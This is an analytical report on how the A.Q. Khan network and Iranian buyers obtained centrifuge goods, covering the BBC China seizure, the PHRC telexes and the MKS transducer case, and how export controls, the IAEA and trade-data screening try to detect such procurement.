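Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. A packing list from August 2002 named a different Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods sent to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. In a speech Outlook India published as *'Proliferation Cannot Be Tolerated'*, President George W. Bush said Tahir used his computer business in Dubai as cover for moving centrifuge parts. The police found SCOPE's delivery notes and packing lists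 for shipments to Dubai but no document showing an export to Libya.

*AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions repackaging in free trade zones as part of this kind of trade. In this case there is no sign that anyone relabelled the goods, since the boxes still had SCOPE's logo on them when officials opened them in Italy. Tahir could hide the destination from SCOPE just by arranging a second shipment from Dubai.

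### What was on the BBC China

The fourth SCOPE consignment left Dubai on the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship. After passing through the Suez Canal, it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and American military trucks took those containers to a guarded warehouse.

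The Malaysian police listed 25,442 aluminium parts of nine kinds from the containers, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps, 4,525 flanges and 10,549 positioners. Laufer estimates that the cargo held components for 1,000 centrifuges, but the quantities were uneven, with only 608 top spacers and 400 clamp holders. The listed parts made up about 2.5 percent of the million in the full order. None was a rotating part, so Libya could not have built a working centrifuge from this cargo alone.

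The searchers missed another container of P-2 parts on the same ship. It reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the country publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. The agency mentions the delivery in a footnote to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). According to Business Recorder, an expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the parts had come from Turkey through Dubai.

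Tahir told the police about other goods that got through. He said the BBC China had also carried aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, for a workshop where Libya planned to make centrifuge parts. These goods may have been in the container that arrived in March, though his description does not match the IAEA's. He also said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai without trouble. The police relied on his word for both claims.

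Libya had also received large quantities of P-2 parts since December 2002. IAEA inspectors who examined its stock in January 2004 found the parts still in unopened boxes. Libyan officials said some components they had ordered never arrived, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Investigators therefore could not assume that Libya's stock included everything the network had produced.

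### How intelligence agencies followed the shipment

President Bush and the CIA's director, George Tenet, both credited spies with exposing the network. Bush said in February 2004 that intelligence officers had monitored the travel of Khan and his senior associates, recorded the network's conversations and penetrated its operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. He also said that American intelligence had tracked the cargo from the Malaysian factory to Dubai, where it was loaded onto the German-owned ship, as CNN (2004) reported. Tenet had said in a speech a few days earlier that spies had penetrated the network, as O'Clery reported in *CIA claims it knew of Pakistan network*.

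Both men had an interest in taking credit, and Tenet was defending the CIA over its failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But British assessments from the time support much of what they said. The Joint Intelligence Committee, senior officials who assess intelligence for the British government, had evidence by April 2000 linking Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it was warning that the network would mass-produce components. In March 2002 it knew that Khan was working through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. SCOPE sent the first of its four shipments nine months later.

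Events after the seizure also suggest that intelligence led investigators to the trade records. On 10 November 2003, CIA and MI6 officers met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch and named Tahir and SCOPE. The Malaysian police then collected delivery notes from the factory. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reports that newspapers also learned of Bikar from intelligence sources.

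It is less clear who the agents were or when they began. RUSI writes that Western intelligence had moles inside the network by the time of the seizure. Some reports say Urs Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. ISIS used Bikar's papers to test the earlier date. In March 2002, at Tinner's request, SCOPE faxed Bikar drawings of 15 tubes to document their poor quality, and Bikar asked its own supplier for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes the supplier had delivered were substandard. Tinner later said he had falsified some centrifuge components, and ISIS argues that a saboteur would not have worked so hard to ensure quality. The argument is not conclusive, because an agent posing as a competent consultant would also have had to complain about bad metal.

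Customs officers could remove the cargo but probably would not have recognised it without help. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts said they could fit many industrial or household devices, and that an observer would need to know about the network before guessing at a nuclear use. The police had reasons to stress this, because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent group, according to the Taipei Times (2008), and the investigation cleared the company. But the parts were plain aluminium rings, tubes and flanges, which an officer opening a crate at random might well have accepted as machinery parts. Even the officials looking for centrifuge components at Taranto left a container of them on board.

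The seizure gave the American and British governments physical proof, which let them show Libya how much they knew without revealing all their sources. They did so while Libya was still deciding whether to admit to its full programme. Libya renounced nuclear weapons on 19 December 2003.

### What trade records could and could not show

The earliest of the published Bikar papers, a fax about an urgent delivery of preforms, dates from October 2001, two years before the seizure. An investigator who had read the whole file then would have seen a small Malaysian firm buying hundreds of tonnes of aluminium, some of it as controlled rotor tubes. But these were private business papers, and no published evidence suggests that a customs officer or trade analyst discovered the network from them. Customs data would have shown less, because the metal left Singapore as aluminium tube or bar, and SCOPE's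 goods left Malaysia for a trading company in Dubai.

Intelligence agencies may still have used business records in secret. By early 2003 British intelligence had details of banks in several countries and the names of shipping companies that the network used. An agent could have copied that information from invoices or bills of lading, or heard it in conversation. If records did help, the agencies probably got them because they had already penetrated the network or were watching its members.

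Records became much more useful once investigators knew which companies to examine. One delivery note from November 2001 concerns preforms for P-2 motor housings. SCOPE's predecessor in Malaysia bought them from Bikar in Singapore and had them sent to Kirag, a Swiss company, for machining. The finished housings went to Turkey, where another part of the network inserted the motors, and then to Libya. The trail for this one component ran through five countries, so no single customs service would have seen all of it. The IAEA eventually listed 13 countries with entities involved in making or shipping Libya's P-2 components and equipment.

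The IAEA also used records to check what people told it. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" if the statement agreed with everything the agency had found, and "not inconsistent" if nothing credible contradicted it but there was too little information to confirm it. The agency judged Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent" after inspectors had examined the equipment, taken environmental samples, interviewed Libyan scientists and network members, and obtained information on payments and shipping.

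The IAEA had less evidence for the early years. In December 2003 Libya gave it a timeline that left out all contact with the network before 1995. Members of the network revealed the earlier meetings in 2007, and Libya then supplied details of its dealings in 1984 and from 1989 to 1991. Libya had few papers from the period, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations. The IAEA compared the new account with shipping documents, manufacturers' correspondence and statements from Iranian scientists who had seen and received some of the equipment that Libya had left in Dubai. It judged the account "not inconsistent". Without testimony, inspectors might not have known to look for a 1991 deal.

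Two other purchases remained partly unexplained:

- In 2002 Libya bought about 16 kilograms of uranium compounds for use as laboratory standards. It had no bills or shipping papers for them, and most of the bottles had labels naming substances that contained no uranium. Libya later identified the supplier, but the country where that company claimed to be based told the IAEA that the labels were false.
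- Libya received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 2000 and 2001. By 2008 the IAEA had established the route of the cylinders but not where the uranium came from. American officials said North Korea had supplied it, while Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had spoken of a consignment flown from Pakistan. Kerr, in *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*, found government sources who doubted the North Korean explanation. The IAEA compared impurities in the gas with its records of similar material and found no match.

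Pakistan might have settled some of these questions by letting outsiders interview Khan, but it refused.

### How long the sales went on

Khan's confession in February 2004 is a reasonable end point for measuring the delay because it made public the network's role in all three customers' programmes. The programmes themselves had come to light somewhat earlier. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment that October. The table combines dates and deliveries from Laufer, Mishra, RUSI and the IAEA.

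| Customer | First known deliveries | Time from first delivery to the confession | What it had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings in 1987; first parts around 1989 | About 17 years | P-1 and P-2 drawings and parts for at least 500 centrifuges. It had run uranium gas through up to 19 machines and was building Natanz |
| North Korea | Around 1997 or 2000, depending on the account | 4 to 7 years | Around two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment; what it had built with them was unclear |
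| Libya | Design documents and components in January 1991; complete centrifuges in 1997 | About 13 years | 20 complete P-1s, two P-2s, many P-2 parts but no rotors for the main order, two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and documents on weapon design |

The delay was partly deliberate, because the American and British agencies held off acting against the network to learn its full extent and what it was supplying to other countries. Libya received its two P-2 centrifuges and the uranium hexafluoride after the British assessment of April 2000, and the weapon documents followed in late 2001 or early 2002. Musharraf had forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001, partly over suspicions about his exports, but deliveries continued. Waiting may have made it possible to break up the whole network, since an earlier seizure would have warned Khan before the agencies knew all of his suppliers. But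 it also left Libya with a weapon design that it might have used or passed on.

Iran made the most progress, although Libya had ordered far more from the network and had received a weapon design. Iran had more time and its own engineers, and it later did much of its own buying. Libya had completed none of its test cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) by April 2002, when it packed up and moved the equipment for security reasons. Ranking the two countries by their orders alone would have put Libya well ahead.

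## What did Iran's purchases reveal, and what got through?

Khan's network sold Iran drawings and parts for its first centrifuges, but Iran wanted to build most of its machines itself. To do so it needed metals, carbon fibre and instruments from abroad, which its buyers ordered in the names of universities, trading companies and private individuals. Foreign governments stopped some shipments, usually after an intelligence tip, but others left with valid export licences. Iran had tested no more than 19 centrifuges by early 2004 but had installed about 19,000 by the time it signed a nuclear agreement in 2015.

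### The goods Iran had to import

A centrifuge enriches more uranium the faster its rotor spins, so the rotor has to be light and very strong. In 2014 the UN Panel of Experts, which had monitored sanctions on Iran for the Security Council since 2010, examined photographs of centrifuges that Iran had put on display and asked experts which parts the country could make. The table gives the experts' assessment, from the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014).

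| Material | Use in the centrifuge | Source in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 6000-series aluminium | Outer casing of the IR-1, Iran's version of Khan's P-1 | Iran made the metal and the casing |
| 7000-series aluminium | IR-1 rotor tube, with a wall about 1 mm thick | Iran imported the alloy and made the tube |
| Maraging steel, a very strong alloy | Bellows, the flexible joints in the IR-1 rotor | Iran imported the steel and made the bellows |
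| Carbon fibre | Rotor of the more advanced IR-2m | Iran imported the fibre and made the rotor |

Iran could therefore shape the parts but relied on foreign producers for the strongest materials. Some experts told the Panel that Iran could not make 7000-series aluminium of sufficient quality. The UN Panel of Experts (2012) had already named high-grade carbon fibre as a critical item for the more advanced machines. All these materials have civilian uses, and carbon fibre is used especially in aircraft.

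A plant also needs equipment around the centrifuges. Vacuum pumps remove the air that would slow the rotors, frequency changers for the motors must reach about 1,000 hertz, and pressure transducers measure the gas pressure in the pipes. Fewer than ten firms in the world make transducers suitable for enrichment, according to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016), so they should be easier to control than valves or aluminium. The control list covers only valves with a bellows seal and a certain size and metal content, and experts told the UN Panel that these make up a small share of the valves in an industrial nuclear plant. Many of the rest resemble valves that Iran's petrochemical industry buys anyway.

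### The telexes of the Physics Research Center

From 1989 until at least 1998, the Physics Research Center (PHRC) occupied a military-owned site in north Tehran called Lavisan Shian. Its buyers wrote to suppliers by telex, a network of teleprinters that each had a number, like telephones. About 1,600 of these messages from the late 1980s and early 1990s later reached ISIS, the American research group that had obtained Bikar's invoices. According to Albright and Brannan's *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, they include attempts to buy goods for centrifuges, uranium conversion and heavy water production, as well as computer codes useful to a weapons programme.

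The goods included vacuum equipment, magnets, a balancing machine, 45 cylinders of fluorine and an instrument for analysing uranium hexafluoride, according to *Concentric Circles* (Stein, 2014). One of Khan's associates had given Iran a list of European suppliers in 1987. Stein thinks a copy went to Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, a former faculty member at Sharif University of Technology who ran the PHRC.

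Shahmoradi placed many orders in Sharif's name, so they looked to suppliers like a university's purchases of laboratory equipment. In 1991 the head of the university, Ali Akbar Salehi, who later became Iran's foreign minister, signed a guarantee to a European firm that students would use its goods for teaching and research. The payments revealed the PHRC's role. When the supplier had trouble getting its money from the Frankfurt branch of Iran's Bank Sepah, the branch sent its questions to the PHRC's telex number rather than to the university. Albright and Brannan found the same pattern in other purchases, with Sharif named on the first order and the PHRC appearing when payment was due.

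Intelligence analysts noticed the telex number at the time. The goods were dual-use and proved little, but the analysts knew that the PHRC had contracts with the Iranian military, according to the news agency IPS. By December 1993, a senior German export official had told the trade journal Nucleonics Week that Germany would block any transfer with Sharif as the declared end user. The PHRC then used Sharif less, but it also ordered through Amir Kabir University and Kala Naft, a purchasing company for the oil and gas industry that Britain and Japan sanctioned only about ten years later.

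Suppliers sometimes stopped a sale themselves. In one inquiry, the buyers indicated that the items were "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment", and the company declined to quote a price because it feared breaking export law.

One order can be followed almost from start to finish. In late 1990 a telex from Sharif's number asked the Vienna agent of Canberra Industries, an American instrument maker, for two whole body counters, which measure radioactive material inside a person. Albright and Brannan (2012), in *The Telexes*, reconstruct what followed:

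- **Licensing.** Canberra applied to the US Commerce Department twice, naming Sharif's health physics department as the recipient. In August 1991 and January 1992 the department replied that the counters did not need an individual licence. It did refuse a separate instrument, a multi-channel analyser, because it considered Sharif an inappropriate recipient.
- **Correspondence.** By April 1992 messages about the order carried the PHRC's telex number, although they were still addressed to the university.
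- **Delivery.** The counters had left for Iran by April 1993. Canberra's technicians installed them in two trailers inside a garage near Karaj, about 45 minutes west of Tehran, at a site with no signs and a few tractors.
- **Discovery.** In 2003 the IAEA learned that there was a counter in a trailer at Lavisan Shian. Satellite images showed Iran demolishing the buildings there soon afterwards, and in June 2004 inspectors saw both counters and one of the trailers.

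Canberra's staff had installed the equipment but did not know who would use it, because the buyer could tow it away. An end-use check at Karaj would have found the counters working and in the declared country, but not at the university department in Tehran named in the licence papers. That discrepancy alone might have raised questions.

Iran told the IAEA that orders in the PHRC's name were really for Sharif, and that the counters were for its Atomic Energy Organization's nuclear medicine and agriculture centre at Karaj. The Sharif explanation fits the counters badly, since nobody installed them at the university. But whole body counters protect workers from radiation and do not enrich uranium, so a false end user for them does not show what the magnets and the fluorine were for. Stein concedes that Shahmoradi could have wanted that equipment for the physics department. Taken together, the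 orders make a stronger case for a secret enrichment project, because they cover so many steps of the work and the payments lead back to one military site.

### The transducers from Shanghai

MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, makes pressure transducers that need an American licence for export to China and may not be exported to Iran. Its products reached Iran through Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, and Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, an Iranian importer who also worked for the Iranian company Eyvaz. According to the indictment as summarised by the US Department of Justice (2014), Cheng and Jamili had done business since 2005, and Cheng had sold Jamili thousands of Chinese-made parts with nuclear applications before they turned to MKS in February 2009.

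Employees of MKS's subsidiary in Shanghai helped Cheng. One set up two shell companies in China and entered them as the end users, while others put the names of real Chinese firms on the purchase orders they sent to head office in Andover. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* explains that head office did not know the names were false and copied them into its licence applications. The Commerce Department granted the licences. Cheng inspected the transducers in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone, removed their serial numbers and sent them on to Iran. The actual end user was Kalaye Electric, a subsidiary of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, which used Kalaye for work on centrifuges.

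In the records, the American half of this route looked almost entirely legitimate. MKS had an order from its own subsidiary, a licence and a named Chinese customer, and the transducers did go to Shanghai. A trade analyst would have seen an American manufacturer supplying its Chinese office. Telephoning the listed customers could have uncovered the fraud, because the real firms among them had not ordered the goods and the other two barely existed.

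Published figures for the number of transducers differ widely. Cheng admitted in his guilty plea to causing the export of 185 in 2009, according to the US Department of Justice. The Wisconsin Project reports that he ordered more than 1,000 between April 2009 and January 2011. ICE, the customs agency that investigated him, puts the number supplied at nearly 2,000 in *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. The figure of 185 covers a single year and only what Cheng admitted, so it is best read as a minimum.

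It is unclear what first led investigators to Cheng. Prosecutors pointed to published photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the enrichment plant at Natanz, which showed MKS transducers on the centrifuge pipework. If the photographs were the first clue, Iran's publicity office exposed a route that the licensing system had approved. A grand jury indicted Cheng in November 2013. In January 2016, a federal court in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison, which ICE called the longest American sentence for export violations up to then.

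The indictment also resolved a question about a shipment of bellows that the UN Panel of Experts had been investigating. The shipping documents correctly named Jamili and his firm, Nicaro Engineering, as the recipient, but the Panel had found nothing to connect them with anyone under sanctions. The American court papers supplied the connection to Iran's enrichment programme.

### What governments seized

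The Panel investigated 30 cases in the year to June 2014. Governments had stopped the goods, in all but one case in a third country, because intelligence indicated that they were for Iran's banned programmes. Only three of the items were on the control lists. Governments seized the others under catch-all rules, which allow officials to stop an unlisted good if they suspect it will be used for weapons. A search of the shipping papers for controlled goods would have missed most of these shipments.

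The largest quantity of controlled material was on the Shahraz, an Iranian-owned ship sailing from China to the port of Bandar Abbas. In December 2012 officials found 1,800 bobbins of carbon fibre on board, weighing 7,200 kilograms. Nobody had disguised the cargo, and the documents and packing gave the exact grade, a product of the Japanese company Toray. Toray's laboratory confirmed that the fibre was above the control threshold. The recipient was a private individual in Mashhad, which was unusual for such a large quantity of this fibre. The Panel traced the shipper's address and fax number to a shipping line already under UN sanctions.

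A shipment of several hundred frequency changers, stopped a month earlier, was harder to judge. They ran at up to 400 hertz, which is below the control threshold and too low for Iran's centrifuges. Several experts told the Panel that engineers could upgrade some of them without much difficulty, but the manufacturer said this was impossible. If the experts were right, Iran had found a way to get a controlled capability by buying uncontrolled devices. However, the same devices also run ordinary factory motors.

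Machine tools raised the same problem. Spanish officials refused export licences to a company in Bilbao, but seven electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks, left Spain anyway in April 2010. Investigators believed that the Turkish buyer was a front for a turbine-blade maker in Tehran. Control lists cover machines that can control two or more rotating axes. These could control one, though the Bilbao company said new software would allow three.

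The Panel seldom learned much more from shipping papers. In eight of the 30 cases it received none. In the others, the named recipient was most often a private individual or a trading company, and in three cases it was a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. In at least five cases, carriers had accepted containers that the shipper owned and had already sealed. Inspectors checking a shipment of stainless steel pipes found ten titanium tubes hidden inside them.

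Buyers also disguised nuclear orders as petrochemical ones. Investigators found a procurement plan for the Arak heavy water reactor in the possession of people who bought parts for it. The plan called for describing the project's owner as a "chemical and petrochemical company". An order for valves under that description would have looked like many others from a country with a large oil industry.

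### What the seizures achieved

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months these controls delayed Iran, or how much they raised its costs. The evidence for delay is mostly indirect. Iran received centrifuge drawings in 1987 but says it did not put uranium gas into a P-1 machine until 1999, and it admitted having trouble making the parts. Difficulty in buying abroad probably contributed to the delay, as did a shortage of trained scientists after the revolution. Stein suspects that secrecy within the programme also slowed it.

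It is easier to show that Iran ended up with poorer equipment. Most of the 19,000 centrifuges it had installed by 2015 were IR-1s, based on a design from the 1970s, and only about 1,000 were IR-2ms with carbon-fibre rotors. A shortage of good fibre is a likely reason, though the IR-2m was also newer. Export controls could also hinder repairs. About two years after Canberra installed the whole body counters, Iran reported that one had stopped working because of a fault in its multi-channel analyser, the kind of instrument the US government had refused to sell separately. Canberra had no licence to repair it.

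Sanctions on banks made trade slower and more expensive. A legal expert told the Panel about a sale worth several million euros in which the Iranian customer paid 30 percent through a bank. A money exchanger in Tehran then arranged the rest through a partner abroad, who delivered cash by hand or had third parties pay it into the seller's account. The expert called the method risky and expensive. The Panel had no proof that Iran paid for nuclear goods this way, and honest importers faced the same costs.

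Iran adapted by buying goods in a less finished state. The Panel inspected more shipments of raw material than in earlier years, and governments reported that Iran was copying foreign parts, including frequency changers. This made purchases harder to recognise, because it is harder to tell what a bar of metal is for than a machined rotor. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013) reported that ISIS had found evidence that Iran also tried, around early 2012, to order 100,000 ring magnets from China, enough for as many as 50,000 centrifuges. Whether the magnets arrived is unknown.

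Counting seizures is a poor way to measure the trade. Several governments told the Panel that they had seen fewer purchases since mid-2013, when Iran elected a president who favoured negotiation. A year later the Panel had no new confirmed cases. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*, the Panel said that Iran might have been buying less or that governments might have withheld reports to protect the talks. Reports also reached the Panel from a few months to several years after a seizure, so a year without new cases could also reflect late reporting.

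### A legal route for purchases

The 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 created a Procurement Channel for the nuclear-related goods that Iran could still buy. The channel was meant partly to make cheating easier to recognise. Every permitted sale of a listed good would have an approval on file, so a listed good without one would be a violation, whatever its stated use.

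The seller's government applied by sending the Security Council a proposal that named the goods and the end user. The Council passed it to the Joint Commission, made up of Iran and the governments that had negotiated the agreement. A working group under an EU coordinator reviewed the proposal, and the Commission then recommended approval or disapproval to the Council, which decided. Under rules published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2016), the coordinator could return a proposal without action if the goods did not need approval, and the Commission reported to the Council every six months. Iran had to let the exporting country check how Iranian buyers used dual-use goods, and let the IAEA check goods made specially for nuclear work.

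Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in almost ten years, but that number is a poor guide to how much Iran was buying outside the channel. One reason for the low number is that a good below the control threshold needed approval only if the exporting government thought it risky, and most of the items in the Panel's 30 cases had been below the threshold. Iran's enrichment programme also needed fewer parts for a time, because the agreement made it put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, where they could serve as spares. Companies were also put off because they had to wait for several governments to agree to an application. After the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, a firm with UN approval could still lose its American bank or customers.

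Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, by 2021. Israeli and American air strikes badly damaged its enrichment plants in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was in breach, which started a 30-day process for restoring the old UN sanctions. The sanctions, including the ban on supplying Iran's enrichment programme, returned in late September, and the Procurement Channel closed.

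Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions are back in force. Rebuilding centrifuges on a large scale would again require carbon fibre, strong alloys and instruments, and both Cheng's transducers and the fibre on the Shahraz left from China on the last leg of their journey. Britain and France would consider a similar cargo leaving a Chinese port today a breach of the sanctions, but China, whose customs officers would have to stop it, would not.

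## Can trade data alone find a hidden nuclear programme?

Trade records helped investigators in Iraq, Libya and Iran once they knew which companies to look at. Finding a programme that nobody suspects is much harder, because an analyst has to pick a handful of shipments out of millions without knowing who sent or received them. Researchers have not yet published a case of anyone doing this from trade data alone. They have had more success starting with companies already linked to a known programme and using shipment records to find others.

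### Which customs codes point to nuclear goods?

The Harmonized System has about 5,000 groups of goods, and few of them match the nuclear control lists. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, looked for the codes that tell a nuclear analyst most. For each code they multiplied two probabilities:

P(nuclear | HS code) = P(listed | HS code) × P(nuclear | listed)

The first is the share of trade under the code that meets a Nuclear Suppliers Group specification, which trade control experts estimated from control lists and trade data. The second is the share of those listed goods that goes to nuclear uses, which nuclear specialists estimated. Both groups gave only orders of magnitude. As an invented example, if one in a hundred instruments under a code is a listed pressure transducer, and one in ten listed transducers goes to a nuclear plant, one in a thousand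 instruments under that code is a listed transducer going to a nuclear plant.

Seventeen goods scored high enough to enter the Atlas:

| Relevance of the HS code | Goods |
|---|---|
| Highest | Uranium ore; natural uranium; enriched uranium and plutonium; reactors and their parts; unused reactor fuel |
| High | Thorium ore; heavy water; beryllium |
| Medium | Depleted uranium and thorium; zirconium; isotope-separation machinery |
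| Low | Radioactive elements and isotopes; used reactor fuel; nickel powder; tungsten articles; tantalum articles; high-purity magnesium |

Surprisingly, isotope-separation machinery ranks only as medium even though it has its own code, and used reactor fuel ranks as low. One possible reason is that traders sometimes use these codes for other goods by mistake.

The table leaves out frequency changers, pressure transducers, carbon fibre, maraging steel and aluminium tubes because their trade codes also cover too much ordinary trade. These were among the goods that Iraq, Libya and Iran tried hardest to buy. The Atlas is therefore better suited to following reactor fuel and equipment, which countries mostly trade openly, than to finding a secret centrifuge plant.

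The formula also leaves out unlisted goods that end up in nuclear plants. A complete calculation would add a second term for them. That term would have been large for Iran, because most of the goods seized on their way there were unlisted.

The Atlas uses annual trade totals for 213 countries, which the French research centre CEPII compiles from UN statistics. CEPII reconciles what exporting and importing countries report, which makes the totals more consistent but may also hide a discrepancy that was a sign of diversion. The Atlas compares each good's share of a country's trade with its share of world trade. A country without reactors that imports an unusual amount of zirconium would stand out, although chemical plants use zirconium too. An official would then need other sources to identify the buyer.

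### How the IAEA uses trade information

*Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) reports that the IAEA had noticed weak signs of nuclear activity in Libya before December 2003 but did not know whether they mattered. Tarvainen headed the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which the agency created in November 2004 in response to the Libyan case. The IAEA had previously organised its checks around nuclear sites and then around individual countries, whereas Khan's suppliers had worked across more than a dozen countries. The new unit brought together all the agency's information on procurement networks, followed the known ones and looked for others.

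Part of the IAEA's information comes from the Additional Protocol, which *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) describes as a voluntary supplement to a country's inspection agreement. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. Governments that adopt it report their exports of specially designed nuclear equipment and certain reactor materials. The reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, even if the country exported nothing, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Each report lists the item, quantity, date and place of intended use in the receiving country. If a government reports sending centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no enrichment work, the IAEA has good reason to ask questions.

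These reports have several gaps:

- **Imports.** Governments report them only if the IAEA asks. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues, in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*, find this surprising, because the IAEA evaluates one country at a time and would learn most about it from what it buys.
- **Dual-use goods.** The list of reportable equipment largely matches the nuclear control list of 1995 and does not cover dual-use goods, so a government need not report carbon fibre or pressure transducers.
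- **Countries outside the protocol.** Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) counts 46 countries that had a comprehensive inspection agreement but no Additional Protocol in force.
- **Exports the government does not know about.** Malaysia could not have reported SCOPE's centrifuge parts as nuclear exports while it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Tarvainen points to free trade zones, where controls may be minimal, and adds that a government involved in secret nuclear work will not declare it.

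In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments and companies about exports that officials had refused and enquiries that suppliers had turned down. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 governments, and several were providing this information.

An analyst can learn more from a failed enquiry than from a customs declaration, because the buyer has to describe what he wants to someone who understands it. The technical specification revealed the purpose of Iraq's order for capacitors. If the supplier refuses, customs has no record because nothing crosses a border. But governments share information about enquiries voluntarily. The IAEA's secretariat proposed that the board request it from all members, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on a recommendation. In 2009 the agency still did not regularly receive the refusal notices that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group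 send each other. It also keeps what it receives confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often an enquiry has led it to an undeclared programme.

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, who compares governments' declarations with national trade statistics, the UN's Comtrade database, industry websites and the IAEA's own records of technical assistance. She checks whether quantities, dates, addresses and the names of suppliers and recipients agree. The IAEA monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly but looks at carbon fibre, lasers, mass spectrometers and pressure transducers case by case. If the records disagree, the IAEA can question the government or send inspectors. The comparison is less useful for a country that has declared nothing, because if its purchases are recorded under ordinary industrial codes, there may be no inconsistency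 to find.

Prices can sometimes separate controlled goods from ordinary ones under the same customs code. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, tests this on HS 9026.20, which covers instruments for measuring pressure. A controlled transducer cost about $1,000, more than most ordinary gauges. The researchers took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept only the entries with an average price between $800 and $1,200 for a closer look.

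An average can mislead, however, because one instrument at $5,500 and nine at $500 also average $1,000. The method works better on single shipments or very small monthly totals. Even then, it can identify the type of instrument but not the type of user, because chemical plants and chip factories buy the same transducers. The MKS transducers that Sihai Cheng sent on to Iran might well have passed the price test when they entered China, but so would those that Chinese chip factories were buying.

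### Screening a million shipments

A computer can consider many features of a shipment at once. In *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, Nelson, a former IAEA trade analyst, proposes a method that customs authorities could run on their export declarations. An authority would choose one controlled good, such as maraging steel, and collect records of past exports that carried its control number. It would then collect records of uncontrolled shipments under the HS codes that exporters had used for that good.

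Nelson would train a random forest to distinguish controlled shipments from uncontrolled ones. A random forest consists of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each of which classifies a shipment by features such as its weight, value, quantity and destination, and the majority vote determines the result. Because controlled goods are rare (licensed goods made up 2.7 percent of US exports by value in 2018), the model could score well by classifying every shipment as uncontrolled. To prevent this, Nelson would add artificial examples of controlled shipments, made by blending the features of similar real ones.

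Nelson did not run his proposed model on real declarations. The model would learn from exporters who had declared their goods honestly, so it might catch a firm that had neglected to get a licence but miss one that had falsified the weight and value. It also would not have helped with the MKS transducers, which had licences.

Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, ran a related screen on 100,000 real trade records, looking for unusual prices per kilogram, exceptionally large trades and vague descriptions. It flagged 1,288 shipments, or about 1.3 percent, as high priority for customs officers to review. The flagged shipments were not confirmed offences, and the goods had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the flag rate gives an idea of how much work a screen can create.

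Suppose a country imports a million shipments in a year and ten of them are for a secret weapons programme. Suppose also that a screen catches 90 percent of the weapons shipments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | For the weapons programme | All other trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 | about 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 989,990 | about 989,991 |

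Only nine of about 10,009 flagged shipments are weapons shipments, or roughly one in 1,100. The screen is accurate by most standards, and it cuts the number of shipments to check by a factor of 100. But weapons shipments are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary trade produces far more false alarms than real finds. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one ordinary shipment in 110,000.

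A second screen would help if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. With the same error rates, it would leave about eight real shipments and 100 false ones. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap. Both screens might wrongly flag an expensive laboratory instrument, one because of its price per kilogram and the other because so few companies import it.

Analysts can also add up the flags for each company, which they could not do with trade totals. If one firm received all ten weapons shipments, the screen would flag about nine of its deliveries, while an ordinary firm with ten deliveries would usually have none flagged. However, the screen might also flag every delivery to an honest importer of vacuum pumps, and a careful buyer can spread orders over several names, as Iran's buyers did.

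### Starting from a known company

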